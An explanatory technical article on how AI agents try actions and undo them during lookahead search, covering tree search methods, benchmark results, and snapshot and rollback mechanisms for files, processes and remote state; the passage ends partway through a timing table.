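# Checkpoint, fork and rollback of live environments for agent lookahead search

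## How an agent tries an action and takes it back

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using a computer to run commands, edit files, click through web pages and call outside services. Most agents take one action at a time and carry on from whatever results. Some look ahead instead. They try an action, observe what happens, return the computer to its earlier condition and try something else before settling on a course. A chess program also looks ahead, but it tries moves on a copy of the board, so the actual game is unaffected. An agent in a live environment changes the machine itself, for example by upgrading its software, so it needs both a method for choosing which actions to try and a way to undo them.

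### The loop and the three kinds of state

A harness, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, runs the agent in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until a reply contains no further request. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an influential formulation of this cycle of observing, choosing and acting for language models. In its notation, the model picks an action aₜ based on a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the observations and actions so far. Between actions, the model may also write "thoughts", which lengthen the context but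 affect nothing outside it.

Newcomers easily confuse an agent's context with the computer it acts on, because the model learns about the computer only through the context. Agent context is the text and images the model uses to choose its next action: instructions, past actions and their results. Environment state is everything the agent's actions can change, and it has two parts. Local state consists of the files, processes and memory inside the machine or container that the agent's operator controls (a container is an isolated part of a machine, with its own files and processes). Remote state is whatever outside services hold, such as the rows of a hosted database, and the agent can reach it only through those services' interfaces. State is local if the operator controls the machine or container that holds it, regardless of distance, so a database that runs inside the agent's own container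 is local state.

Suppose a web shop's checkout starts failing and a customer complains. The operator asks an agent to repair the checkout and then email the customer. The shop's code runs in a container the operator controls, but a hosting company keeps the orders database and a mail provider sends the shop's email. The checkout is failing because the payment library now returns reference numbers too long for their database column, though the agent doesn't know this at the start. Three repairs look plausible. The agent can upgrade the library in case a newer release returns shorter numbers, patch the shop's code to shorten them, or widen the column.

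### From cutting the prompt to restoring the machine

Undoing a step was simple in early work on search with language models. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each state in the search consisted only of the puzzle and the reasoning so far, so going back meant dropping the last few lines. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles with search, against 4% when it reasoned straight through. Around 60% of the straight-through attempts had already failed after their first step. This supports the case for lookahead, because a solver can't recover from an early mistake unless it can return to the point before it.

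Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended tree search to agents that use tools. Part of their motivation was that, in many language tasks, an agent can return to any step by pasting in the earlier text. This works for answering questions from Wikipedia, where an action is a lookup that does not change the encyclopedia, but it does not work in every environment. They list as a limitation that their method assumes the environment can be reverted.

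The assumption fails once an action writes to disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives three common examples: `rm`, which deletes a file, `pip install`, which adds a package, and `sed`, which can rewrite a file in place. If the harness removes the command from the prompt, the deleted file is still gone and the package is still installed. The model then reasons from a context that no longer matches the machine. The two halves of environment state can also become inconsistent with each other. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If only the local part is undone, the report no longer matches the database.

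Four operations let an agent try actions and undo their effects on the environment, which cutting the prompt cannot do. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved version of the environment state that the system can restore later. Rollback returns the environment to an earlier checkpoint. A fork starts one or more isolated copies from the same checkpoint, so the agent can upgrade the library in one copy and patch the code in another without the changes affecting each other. Commit makes the result of one branch the real state and discards the other branches.

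All four are harder to implement than their definitions suggest. A checkpoint has to cover both files and processes, as Dong and colleagues stress, because rolling back only the files leaves running programs with contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. Two forked containers that write to the same hosted database are not isolated unless the database service can branch too. The four definitions also don't cover the agent's context, so a system's designers have to decide what happens to it. Guo and colleagues leave the context intact and add a note describing the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts from it, so that the model still has a record of what failed.

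### Three ways back

*Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a system can return to an earlier state: replaying actions, restoring a snapshot or reversing each step.

Replay resets the environment to its starting point and repeats the actions that led to the wanted state. It requires only a log of those actions and a clean start, but it takes longer as the number of actions grows, and it reaches the wanted state only if the actions have the same effects the second time. For example, a command that installs the newest release of a library may fetch a different release tomorrow. Replay also repeats effects outside the environment, so if one of the actions emailed a customer, the customer receives the email again.

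Restoring a snapshot returns the environment directly to a saved state, without replaying or undoing the actions in between. The time this takes depends on how much data the system has to save and load, and hardly at all on the number of actions. Copy-on-write reduces the amount of data by letting copies share everything unchanged and duplicating a piece only when one copy changes it. Snapshots can only restore state that the operator is able to capture. The shop's operator can snapshot the container but not the customer's inbox.

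Reversal offsets each step, from last to first, with a compensating action, such as a refund for a charge. It is often the only option for remote state, because many services offer refunds but not snapshots. However, someone must define an inverse for every kind of action and save the data it will need in advance. For example, undoing a deletion of database rows requires a saved copy of them. Compensating actions also may not fully restore the earlier state. After a charge and a refund, the customer's balance is correct, but the bank statement shows both transactions.

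### The repair as a tree

The agent's options in the web shop form a small tree. The root is the broken shop, which the operator's system has saved as a checkpoint. Each of the three branches from it tries one repair, and the agent then places a test order. The order goes through on all three. On the library branch, however, the upgrade has broken the basket page, so a further branch patches that page. On the code branch, two shortened reference numbers might one day coincide. The column branch has no complications. Every branch that works ends with the same step, the email.

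| Step | State it changes | Can the system undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the library | Local | Yes, by restoring the container |
| Patch the code | Local | Yes, by restoring the container |
| Alter the column | Remote | Yes, until a real order fills it with a long number |
| Place a test order | Remote | Mostly, by deleting the new row |
| Send the email | Remote | No; a correction can follow, but the customer may have read the first message |

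Widening the column can become irreversible while the agent is still searching, because once a customer's order has used the extra room, shrinking the column again would damage that order. Sending the email is an irreversible action from the start, meaning that the agent's system can neither undo its effect nor adequately offset it. The system can stage the email, which means holding it back until the system commits the branch that produced it. But it is hard to decide when it is safe to release something that nobody can recall, an old difficulty that distributed systems researchers call the output commit problem.

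### Choosing what to try

Tree search tries several actions from each of several states and uses estimated values to choose where to continue. The estimates usually come from a judge, a model that scores states or candidate actions.

In best-first search, the program keeps a list, called the frontier, of states it has reached but not yet examined, with the most promising at the top. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), the program takes the top state, asks the judge for a score between 0 and 1, and remembers the state if it is the best so far. The agent's model then proposes several next actions, and the program performs each one and adds the resulting states to the frontier. It then backtracks to whichever state is now at the top, which may be in another part of the tree. The search ends when a score passes a threshold or the budget runs out, and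 the agent proceeds to the best state found. Koh and colleagues allowed five actions per state, a depth of five and a budget of 20 states. They ranked each new state by its parent's score, because scoring it immediately would have required more backtracking, which was slow. Their judge works from screenshots and the task instruction, since an agent cannot see all of a site's state. Such a judge could consider the shop's checkout page fixed even though the order never reached the database.

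Monte Carlo tree search relies less on any single score because it averages the rewards from many passes through the tree. Each pass has four phases. In selection, the program moves down from the root, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a state from which it has tried no actions. In expansion, it tries one or more actions there and adds the resulting states to the tree. In simulation, it continues from a new state until the attempt ends and yields a reward. In backpropagation, it uses that reward to update the average for every state along the path.

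Selection commonly follows a rule named UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. Zhou and colleagues write it like this:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

Here s is a child state and p is its parent. V(s) is the estimated value of s, N(s) and N(p) count the visits to each state, ln is the natural logarithm, and w is a weight that the designer sets. The program goes to the child with the highest total. The first term favors states that have given good results so far, and the second is an exploration bonus, which is large for a child that the search has rarely visited. After each pass, the new average is (V_old · (N(s) − 1) + r) / N(s), where N(s) already includes the latest visit.

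Suppose the search has made ten passes from the broken shop, with w = 1. Six went to the library (average value 0.6), three to the code patch (0.5) and one to the column (0.2). The totals come to about 1.22, 1.38 and 1.72, so the next pass goes to the column even though it has the lowest average. This is statistically reasonable, because a single try gives little evidence. But the formula has no term for whether the system can take the action back, so the search will choose a little-tried irreversible step as readily as a little-tried reversible one.

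Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems of limited length, UCT's chance of choosing a wrong first action shrinks towards zero as the number of passes grows. The proof assumes a generative model, a program from which the search can sample the outcome of any action in any state any number of times. A live web shop has no such program. Checkpoints and rollback can substitute for one, but each sample then takes real time on a real machine, so searches make few passes; Zhou and colleagues made between 8 and 50 per task. With so few passes, the guarantee is little help, and the search depends heavily on the model's own scores. When they removed those scores, accuracy on a set of Wikipedia questions dropped from 63% to 37%.

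Best-of-N doesn't use a tree. The agent makes N complete attempts from the same start, and a judge or a test picks the best. This takes one checkpoint and N copies of it, which can run in parallel, and no attempt returns to a midpoint. The drawback is that attempts repeat work. If the upgrade is sound and only the patch to the basket page goes wrong, tree search can return to the moment after the upgrade, but each new best-of-N attempt starts from the broken shop and has to redo the upgrade. Best-of-N also doesn't solve the email problem. If eight attempts each finish the job, the customer will get eight emails unless something intercepts them.

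### Test suites and rival views

Researchers mostly compare these methods on five test suites, all of which let the tester begin each task from a known state.

- WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, has 812 tasks on self-hosted versions of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system.
- *VisualWebArena* (2024) adds 910 tasks, on classifieds, shopping and forum sites, for which the agent must understand images.
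- OSWorld, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications, run inside virtual machines.
- SWE-bench, on which Dong and colleagues tested their system, asks an agent to resolve real issues from software projects on GitHub.
- Terminal-Bench, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes in its version 2.0, has 89 command-line tasks in containers, each with tests that check the result.

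A self-hosted copy of a shop has no real customers, so an agent's good score there is weak evidence of how it would handle the email.

Researchers disagree about how an agent should look ahead. Koh and colleagues search in the environment itself because they think its actual responses best show what an action does. Dong and colleagues favor restoring the whole machine, files and processes together, because a partial restore leaves them inconsistent. Some database engineers would give every attempt its own branch of the data so that the agent doesn't have to repair shared tables afterwards. Builders of web agents often use replay because visitors can't take snapshots of a website. A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't cover other people's machines, so Guo and colleagues reverse outside effects with compensating actions, and others stage them. Advocates of world models, which predict what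 an action would do without performing it, want the agent to act only after it has chosen, so that it sends no emails while comparing options. Sceptics of lookahead search reply that a few complete attempts, or one attempt by a better model, may bring more success for the same money.

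## The case for searching in the real environment

A language model picks an action by sampling from a probability distribution over text, and, as Koh and colleagues point out, the first sample isn't always the best action. The right click may be the model's second or fourth suggestion. Mistakes also compound, because each step starts from wherever the last one left the computer. An agent that chose correctly 95% of the time and could never recover from a wrong step would finish only 36% of 20-step tasks. At 99%, it would finish 82%. Even a small improvement in individual choices therefore makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task, and it may get that improvement by trying several of its suggestions in the real environment before settling on one.

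Advocates want the agent to try candidate actions for real because the outcome often depends on things the model can't see. In the web shop, the agent found that the library upgrade broke the basket page only after upgrading and opening the page. The environment runs the actual code, so its response is the most reliable evidence of what an action does from that state. That response doesn't settle whether the resulting state is good, so the case for real search depends on a judge that can tell better states from worse ones, as well as a dependable way to return to earlier states.

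In two tasks from Koh and colleagues' tests, an agent failed without search but succeeded with it. The first task was to find a classified ad containing a particular image. The agent failed when it took the model's first suggestion at every step, but found the ad when it tried the alternatives. The second task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a shop's comparison list. Without search, the agent added one, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, the same model added one, backed out of several dead ends and added the other with the ninth action it tried.

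### Tree search on websites

Koh and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that tree search helps language-model agents on realistic websites. They used the best-first search described above, with five actions per state, a depth of five and a budget of 20 states.

To propose actions, the program asks GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, for 20 replies, counts how often each action appears and tries the five most frequent. GPT-4o is also the judge. It receives the instruction, the screenshots so far, the actions taken and the page's address, and it labels the task a success (1), a failure (0) or a failure that is on track to succeed (0.5). Single verdicts are noisy, so the program averages 20 of them. For example, a page with 2 success, 12 on-track and 6 failure verdicts scores (2 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 20 = 0.4. The average ranks pages more finely than a single verdict could, but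 a page whose verdicts split evenly between success and failure scores 0.5, the same as a page with 20 on-track verdicts.

Search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. The agent could take at most five actions with or without search. Raising the limit to 30 actions without search increased success on VisualWebArena only to 19.8%, so comparing options helped more than allowing a longer attempt. The relative gain was largest on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. On longer tasks it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%, and Koh and colleagues suspect that these tasks need deeper search trees.

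Llama 3, a weaker open model, gained more than GPT-4o on VisualWebArena (from 7.6% to 16.7%) but less on WebArena (from 7.6% to 10.1%). Its judge was still GPT-4o, so some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model.

Koh and colleagues then varied the parts of the search on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, so each task counts for half a percentage point.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
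| No search | 24.5% |
| Search, one verdict per state | 28.5% |
| Re-ranking of about seven whole attempts | about 30% |
| Search, weaker judge that sees only the current page | 30.0% |
| Search, budget of 5 states | 32.0% |
| Search, five verdicts per state | 32.5% |
| Full search: 20 states, 20 verdicts per state | 37.0% |
| Full search with the task's true result as judge | 43.5% |

Getting more verdicts from the judge improved the agent's score more than adding search did. Search with one verdict per state added 4 points, and increasing that to 20 verdicts added another 8.5. Most of the gain came from shallow search. Looking one action ahead, with five candidates, solved 32.0% of the tasks, compared with 35.0% at a depth of two and 37.0% at a depth of five. This fits the claim that the model's first choice is often wrong, but gives less support to the idea that agents need to look far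 ahead, at least on tasks they must finish in five actions.

Even with a perfect judge, the search failed on 113 of the 200 tasks. Such a judge recognizes a solution as soon as the search reaches one, so in most of these cases the search presumably never reached one within its limits. A judge that gives credit for partial progress could still exceed this 43.5% success rate, because the true result is always 0 or 1 and can't guide the search towards a half-finished solution.

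Re-ranking, which is best-of-N with the same judge, leveled off at around 30% of tasks solved. Tree search with a budget of five states solved 32.0%, and Koh and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as five re-ranking attempts. That lead is only a handful of tasks, too few to show clearly that tree search is better. The stronger argument for tree search is that it kept improving with a larger budget after extra attempts had stopped helping re-ranking. Koh and colleagues also argue that re-ranking is less safe, because the agent has to finish every attempt, including any harmful steps, before the judge sees it.

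All of these scores are now out of date. Even in 2024, improving how the agent receives the page was a quicker way to a high score on WebArena than search, and AgentOccam had reached 43.1% this way. Koh and colleagues regard such improvements as complementary to search, which is plausible, but they tested search only on simpler agents. *WebOperator* (2025), a tree search for web agents, kept the depth of five and the budget of 20 and tried three actions per state.

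By May 2026, *cotomi Act* (2026) had reported 75.7% on all of WebArena. On the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, the agent scored 80.4%, its basic version without extra computation at test time scored 76.5%, and people scored 78.2%. On VisualWebArena, *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) lists 52.9% for WALT, an agent that runs on GPT-5, and 48.7% for its own agent, which uses much smaller open models. The WebChallenger agent still explores the real site, but only once, before it receives any task. A program clicks through the pages and builds a map that the agent can use in every later task. This spreads the work of exploring over many tasks when an agent visits a site often, but the map doesn't show what a particular sequence of changes will lead to.

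Newer suites leave more room for improvement. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted sites, and some of the tasks require the agent to use audio or video. The strongest agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 62.3% within 50 steps. Absolute scores from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do today. Comparisons from that year are still more useful because they show how much search improved a given model, but search has fewer mistakes to correct when the model's first choice is right more often.

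### Monte Carlo tree search on the desktop

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) used Monte Carlo tree search in settings where returning to an earlier state was easy. According to *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026), SWE-Search (Antoniades et al., 2024) runs a similar search over states of a software project, using value estimates and repeated feedback to decide which ones to explore further. Version control makes it easy to return to earlier source code, but a desktop is harder to restore because it also has open windows, half-typed text and running programs.

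*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, February 2026) extended the method to the desktop and tested it on OSWorld. The system uses the selection, expansion and backpropagation phases described earlier, but a judge scores new states directly, so the search doesn't have to run every attempt to the end. After each pass, the model writes a reflection on how the attempt is going, which informs its next proposals. Three further changes address problems specific to language models and graphical interfaces.

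A model asked for five actions may return the same click five times with slightly different coordinates. Agent Alpha filters out these duplicates by reducing each proposed action to its essentials and rejecting any that match another action from the same state. For example, clicks at (300, 450) and (300, 452) that both aim at the download button count as one. If only two distinct actions remain, the search tries just those two, which leaves more of its budget for states where the model proposes more distinct actions.

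A model that grades states one at a time tends to be inconsistent, and may give 0.7 to one screen and 0.5 to another that is just as good. Agent Alpha's judge scores all sibling states together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model first writes down what changed on the screen after each action. The judge then compares these notes and the final screenshots, and is instructed to accept only what it can see. If an agent reports that it has created a file, for instance, the screenshot must show a listing of the folder. In the web shop, a judge with this rule shouldn't give the checkout repair a high score until the agent has brought up the new order's row on the screen.

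The last change is that Agent Alpha keeps the maximum of the scores below each action instead of their average. Suppose opening a menu leads to five attempts that score 0.9, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, while opening a dialog leads to five that score 0.2 each. The average favors the dialog (0.2 against −0.1), and the maximum favors the menu (0.9 against 0.2). An average suits a game in which the opponent or the dice may force a player into the bad outcomes. The maximum suits a desktop that responds the same way each time, because the agent needs only one path that works and can choose it again. However, if the judge mistakenly gives a bad state 0.9, later low scores cannot correct it, so this rule depends on a fairly reliable judge.

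To choose the next action, the program adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried:

total(a) = Q_max(a) + c · √( N / (N(a) + 1) )

Here Q_max(a) is the best score found so far below action a, N(a) is the number of times the search has taken a, N is the total for all actions from the same state, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Like UCT, the formula has no term for whether the system can undo the action.

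Tang and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the total value that a search loses by trying inferior actions instead of the best one. Over T passes, the regret R satisfies

R ≤ Σ ( 8σ² ln T / Δ + (16/3) ln T + 2Δ )

The sum runs over the inferior actions, Δ is how much worse each one is than the best, and σ² is the variation in scores that the model's reflections don't predict. Better reflections therefore shrink the first term. But the bound is too loose to be useful at the scale of the experiments. The proof assumes scores between 0 and 1, so 20 passes can lose at most 20 in total, while the middle term alone is about 16 for each inferior action, or 64 for four of them. The proof also covers a rule that uses averages, whereas the system uses the maximum. The evidence for the design therefore has to come from the tests.

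With GPT-5.2 as its model, Agent Alpha solved 77.29% of OSWorld tasks, above the roughly 72% that people achieve. The strongest competitor in the comparison, a best-of-10 system called Agent S3, solved 72.58%, but it ran on different models (Opus 4.5 and GPT-5), so the whole difference can't be attributed to search. Agent Alpha solved every task in the code editor VS Code and 96% of those in the image editor GIMP, but only 59.14% of tasks that span several applications, compared with 63.90% for best-of-10. These tasks tend to be the longest, so search should help most on them if compounding errors are the main reason to search.

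Tang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running both systems with GPT-5-mini, a small model. Agent Alpha solved 64.27% of tasks and best-of-3 solved 54.29%. Agent Alpha also solved 56 of the 165 tasks that best-of-3 had failed. The percentages imply a net gain of 36 tasks out of 361, so Agent Alpha must have failed about 20 that best-of-3 had solved. On the tasks each system solved, Agent Alpha took 1,116 seconds on average and best-of-3 took 313. Three attempts are a weak baseline for a search that makes up to 20 passes, and best-of-N with the same running time might have closed some of the gap.

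Removing one component at a time shows that success depends heavily on scoring. When the judge scored each state independently, success fell from 64.27% to 57.96%. When the search averaged scores instead of keeping the maximum, it fell to 45.42%, well below best-of-3. A tree search that can return to earlier states may therefore do worse than three straight attempts if it combines its scores badly. Tang and colleagues did not test the system without duplicate removal, so that component's share of the gain is unknown. The benefit of more search levelled off beyond five actions per state and beyond 20 passes.

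They attribute the remaining failures to three causes: the model loses track of earlier information in long tasks, it lacks knowledge of some applications, and the system makes errors when it reconstructs an earlier environment state. Reconstruction errors undermine the search. If the agent returns to a state that differs from the one the judge scored, for example because a dialog box is missing, the score no longer applies and the next action may land on the wrong button. The method treats the desktop as deterministic, so its formulas don't account for these errors.

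OSWorld scores have risen since then. On August 7, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed an agent from Intelligence Indeed first with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with one attempt per task, so a newer model working straight through each task did better than Agent Alpha had done with search half a year earlier. Adding search to Claude Fable 5 might still help, but it could gain at most 14 points.

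OSWorld 2.0, the suite's harder successor, leaves more room for improvement. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, including partial credit. Partial credit makes a large difference on this suite. On a modified version of the tasks and grading, Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring.

### When every branch is a virtual machine

Monte Carlo tree search works best when revisiting a state takes little time and computation, because it uses repeated visits to decide where to look. On a desktop, each branch may need its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with separate files, memory and windows. Clicks take time to register, applications load slowly, and a window may not return to the same state. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues concluded in *ENVS* (June 2026) that adaptive selection did not suit such an environment, and replaced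 it with fixed limits.

At each step, their program samples 32 candidate actions from the model and groups those that do roughly the same thing, such as clicks in the same area of the screen. It keeps at most the three largest groups. The most popular action continues on the current machine, which avoids rebuilding a state that already exists. Each of the others gets a new machine, which repeats the earlier steps and then takes the different action. If all the candidates fall into one group, the program does not branch. Limits on branches per step, branches per task and the number of steps keep resource use predictable. The program computes no values for intermediate states, keeps no visit counts and has no exploration bonus.

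This makes the search simpler, but it can't shift effort towards a branch that is going well. It also discards rare suggestions, so it will miss a solution that depends on an action the model seldom proposes. Koh and colleagues' search has the same limit because it also tries the most frequent suggestions. Search can correct how a model ranks the actions it proposes, but it can't supply an action the model never proposes.

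ENVS can do without a judge because it runs during training, on tasks for which OSWorld supplies a program that checks the final result. The system throws away the branches that fail and turns each step of a successful branch into a training example, in which the model learns to produce the action that was taken at that point. Left alone, easy tasks would dominate the data, because they yield the most successes. ENVS therefore gives each example the weight

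w = (1 − SR)^β / T

up to a maximum, where SR is the share of branches that succeeded on the task, T is the number of examples from that task, and β controls how strongly training favors hard tasks. With β = 1, a task on which 10% of branches succeed gets 4.5 times the total weight of one on which 80% do, however many examples each one yields.

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues used ENVS to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model for operating graphical interfaces, on examples from 86 tasks. They tested it on those tasks and 214 others, counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The share solved rose from 22.7% to 30.3%. ARPO, which trains the model on its own attempts as it makes them, reached 26.7% and used 184 GPU-hours, while ENVS used 138, including the search. Most of the improvement was on the training tasks. On the other 214, the share solved rose from 2.3% to 7.5% (from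 five tasks to 16), so the training helped only a little on tasks it hadn't covered.

Training on search results also widened the range of actions the model proposes. In 54 situations from tasks outside the training set, it spread its choices over the equivalent of about 3.1 different actions, compared with 2.4 before training and 1.9 after training with ARPO. This variety should make the model a better source of candidates for a later search, although Zhou, Zhong and colleagues did not test that.

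*OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses branching to collect training data for specialized software, such as molecule viewers. Saving every state would take too much storage, so the system takes snapshots only of the most promising places to branch. It favors states near the start, which many later paths share, and states where the last action changed the screen a lot. To reach any other state, it restores the nearest earlier snapshot on that state's path and replays the remaining actions, comparing the screen with the recorded one after each step. Snapshots alone reduced the average number of replayed actions only from 15.7 to 14.2. The average fell to 2.7 when the system also ran the long, unbranched end of each path without interruption, because it then had to go back less often.

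To test whether branching yields better training data, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 20,000 examples from tree exploration and another on 20,000 from separate attempts without branching. On ScienceBoard, a suite of tasks in scientific software, the model solved 5.9% of tasks before training, 41.4% after training on the tree examples, and 30.7% after training on the others. Training on a 20,000-example mixture of the two kinds raised the score to 55.0%. Branching seems to add situations that unbranched attempts rarely reach, but it doesn't replace practice at completing whole tasks.

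Searching during training removes one of the main objections to search, because exploration happens on the developers' machines and emails sent in abandoned branches don't reach real customers. The finished agent doesn't search, so it doesn't need rollback, but it also can't check what an action does in the particular environment it faces. Training this way requires many parallel machines, a reliable reset and an automatic test of success, which few real workplaces have. Even on OSWorld, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues had to drop 13 of 368 tasks because those tasks gave unreliable results after the desktop was restored from a snapshot.

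### Letting the agent choose where to resume

Koh and colleagues' search and Agent Alpha use a formula or a queue to choose which state to explore next. In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let the agent's model choose. They object that a score rates each state in isolation, although a state's usefulness changes with what the agent learns on other branches. For example, a failed test on one branch may implicate code that the agent had set aside on another. A score also gives the agent no guidance on what to do after it returns to a state.

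In TreeFlex, the model alternates between two roles, reflecting and working. When it reflects, it sees the task and a short summary of every saved state, then picks one to resume and writes an instruction. The harness restores that state, including a snapshot of the code repository in programming tasks, and the model works with only the history of that path in its context. It stops when it saves a new state or proposes a solution, which it then reviews in the reflecting role. No rule in the program determines when to search deep or broad, so the model has to learn this in training.

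Li and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search this way, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to success. It solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The same model solved 43.3% when they trained it with FoldAgent, which keeps the context short by condensing finished side tasks, and 45.2% with a modified version of FoldAgent.

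Part of this gain seems to come from hiding failed attempts from the model while it works, which cutting the prompt can do without any snapshot. In a second experiment, a smaller model answered research questions from a fixed collection of documents, where there was no environment state to restore. TreeFlex still reached 48.8%, compared with 41.5% for an agent that kept everything in one context.

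Choosing a good state to resume from appears essential. Graviet and Shah had a program rank saved machine states by simple signs of activity, such as edited files, and resumed the agent from the top ones. The agent succeeded in 6 of 25 runs, compared with 17 of 25 when it used the same budget to start over each time.

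## The case for restoring the whole machine

Advocates of whole-machine restoration argue that a search's scores are reliable only if it restores files, memory and running processes together. Dong and colleagues warn that restoring one without the others leaves the machine in a mismatched state, so the scores that follow apply to that state instead of the intended one.

### What breaks when only the files go back

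The web shop's server runs for weeks and loads the shop's code and the payment library into memory when it starts. On the library branch, the agent installs the newer release, restarts the server and places a test order, which goes through. The system then rolls back the files but leaves the server running, so the server still uses the new library even though the old one is back on disk. Next, the agent patches the shop's code to shorten the reference numbers and places another test order. This order also goes through, but only because the upgraded library in memory already returns short numbers. The judge gives the patch a high score even though the server hasn't loaded it. Any bug in the patch won't affect customers until the next restart.

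Restoring only the server's memory causes the opposite problem. The old library is in memory, but the new one is on the disk. When a visitor opens the basket page, the server may load a file it hadn't needed before, get the new release's version and crash. The agent may then blame the crash on whichever repair it is testing.

Restarting the server after each rollback would avoid both problems and is a reasonable fix for a simple web server. But the harness would have to identify which programs to restart, and a restart discards whatever a program holds in memory, such as a paused debugging session or a data set that took minutes to load.

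In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tasks depend on running processes. From each suite, they sampled 100 tasks the agent had already solved and replayed its recorded actions. They crashed the machine once at a random point in each task, then restored different amounts of state. The table gives the share of tasks that still ended correctly.

| State restored after the crash | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
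|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring only the files was often not enough on Terminal-Bench, because it checks the machine itself at the end of a task and its tasks often depend on a background process. Files were enough every time on SWE-bench, which mainly checks the final code changes. A crash ends every process, but a files-only rollback leaves outdated ones running, so the percentages show how often tasks need process state, not how often a files-only rollback would mislead a search.

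A live agent might notice that something is missing and repair it, which a replay of recorded actions can't do. Wu and colleagues compared the two on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks with conversation and files restored. Replay succeeded on 48% of the tasks, but a live model succeeded on only 34%. Some of the model's attempted repairs moved the machine further from the state the task needed.

Ordinary cleanup commands can also fail to stop a process. In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.6 lost about three minutes because a process occupying a network port kept running despite repeated commands to end it. Wu and colleagues estimate that restoring the sandbox would have taken about a second.

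Some people who build such systems disagree. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, observe that coding agents such as Claude Code mostly save files, and infer that restoring files covers most current uses. The SWE-bench result supports them for code repair, but the Terminal-Bench results suggest that restoring only files would often fail when an agent has to set up or run services.

### What each mechanism saves and misses

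Operating systems offer several ways to save state, and most of them cover only part of it.

A virtual machine snapshot saves the machine's memory and processor state, including its operating system. It captures every running program and requires no information about them. Some virtual machine software, such as Firecracker, leaves the disk to a separate snapshot, so the operator has to make sure that both capture the same moment. The main drawback is size, because the snapshot includes an operating system that the agent has barely changed. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the snapshots of E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker, as covering only files, but Dong and colleagues ran E2B's software and measured it saving memory too.

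Docker and Podman can commit a container, which writes its changed files to a new image that can be used to start more containers. A commit keeps edited code and installed packages but drops everything in memory. In the shop, a commit after the library upgrade would keep the new library but lose the running server that had loaded it.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a Linux tool, has the opposite limitation. It freezes a group of processes, writes their memory, threads, process numbers and list of open files to disk, and can later recreate the processes from this record. It doesn't save the contents of the open files, so another mechanism has to restore those before CRIU recreates the processes. Each restored copy also gets its own full memory, even where the contents are identical across copies.

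OverlayFS, a layered copy-on-write filesystem, presents several folders, called layers, to programs as one. The lower layers are read-only and the top layer is writable. When a program changes a file from a lower layer, OverlayFS first copies the file to the top layer, leaving the original unchanged. A checkpoint can be a list of the layers that existed at a given moment. However, OverlayFS doesn't save the memory of running programs. It also fixes its layers when the system mounts the filesystem, so changing them normally means stopping every program that has a file open there.

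Unix's fork() call is the fastest way to copy memory. It creates a second process that shares the first one's memory, and the kernel applies copy-on write to each page (usually 4 KB). But fork() does not copy the whole environment, because both processes still use the same files on disk. The new process also contains only the thread that made the call, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues explain. If another thread held a lock at that moment, the new process may wait for it forever.

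### How long a return takes

Xu and colleagues timed six systems built from these parts. The table gives each system's combined time in seconds for one save and one restore, depending on how much memory or file content had changed.

| System | Nothing changed | 2 GB of memory | 2 GB of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | 0.06 | 1.4 | Not saved |
| Docker commit | 0.42 | Not saved | 6.9 |
| Podman commit | 0.84 | Not saved | 12.9 |
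| Podman with CRIU | 1.7 | 18.2 | 26.6 |
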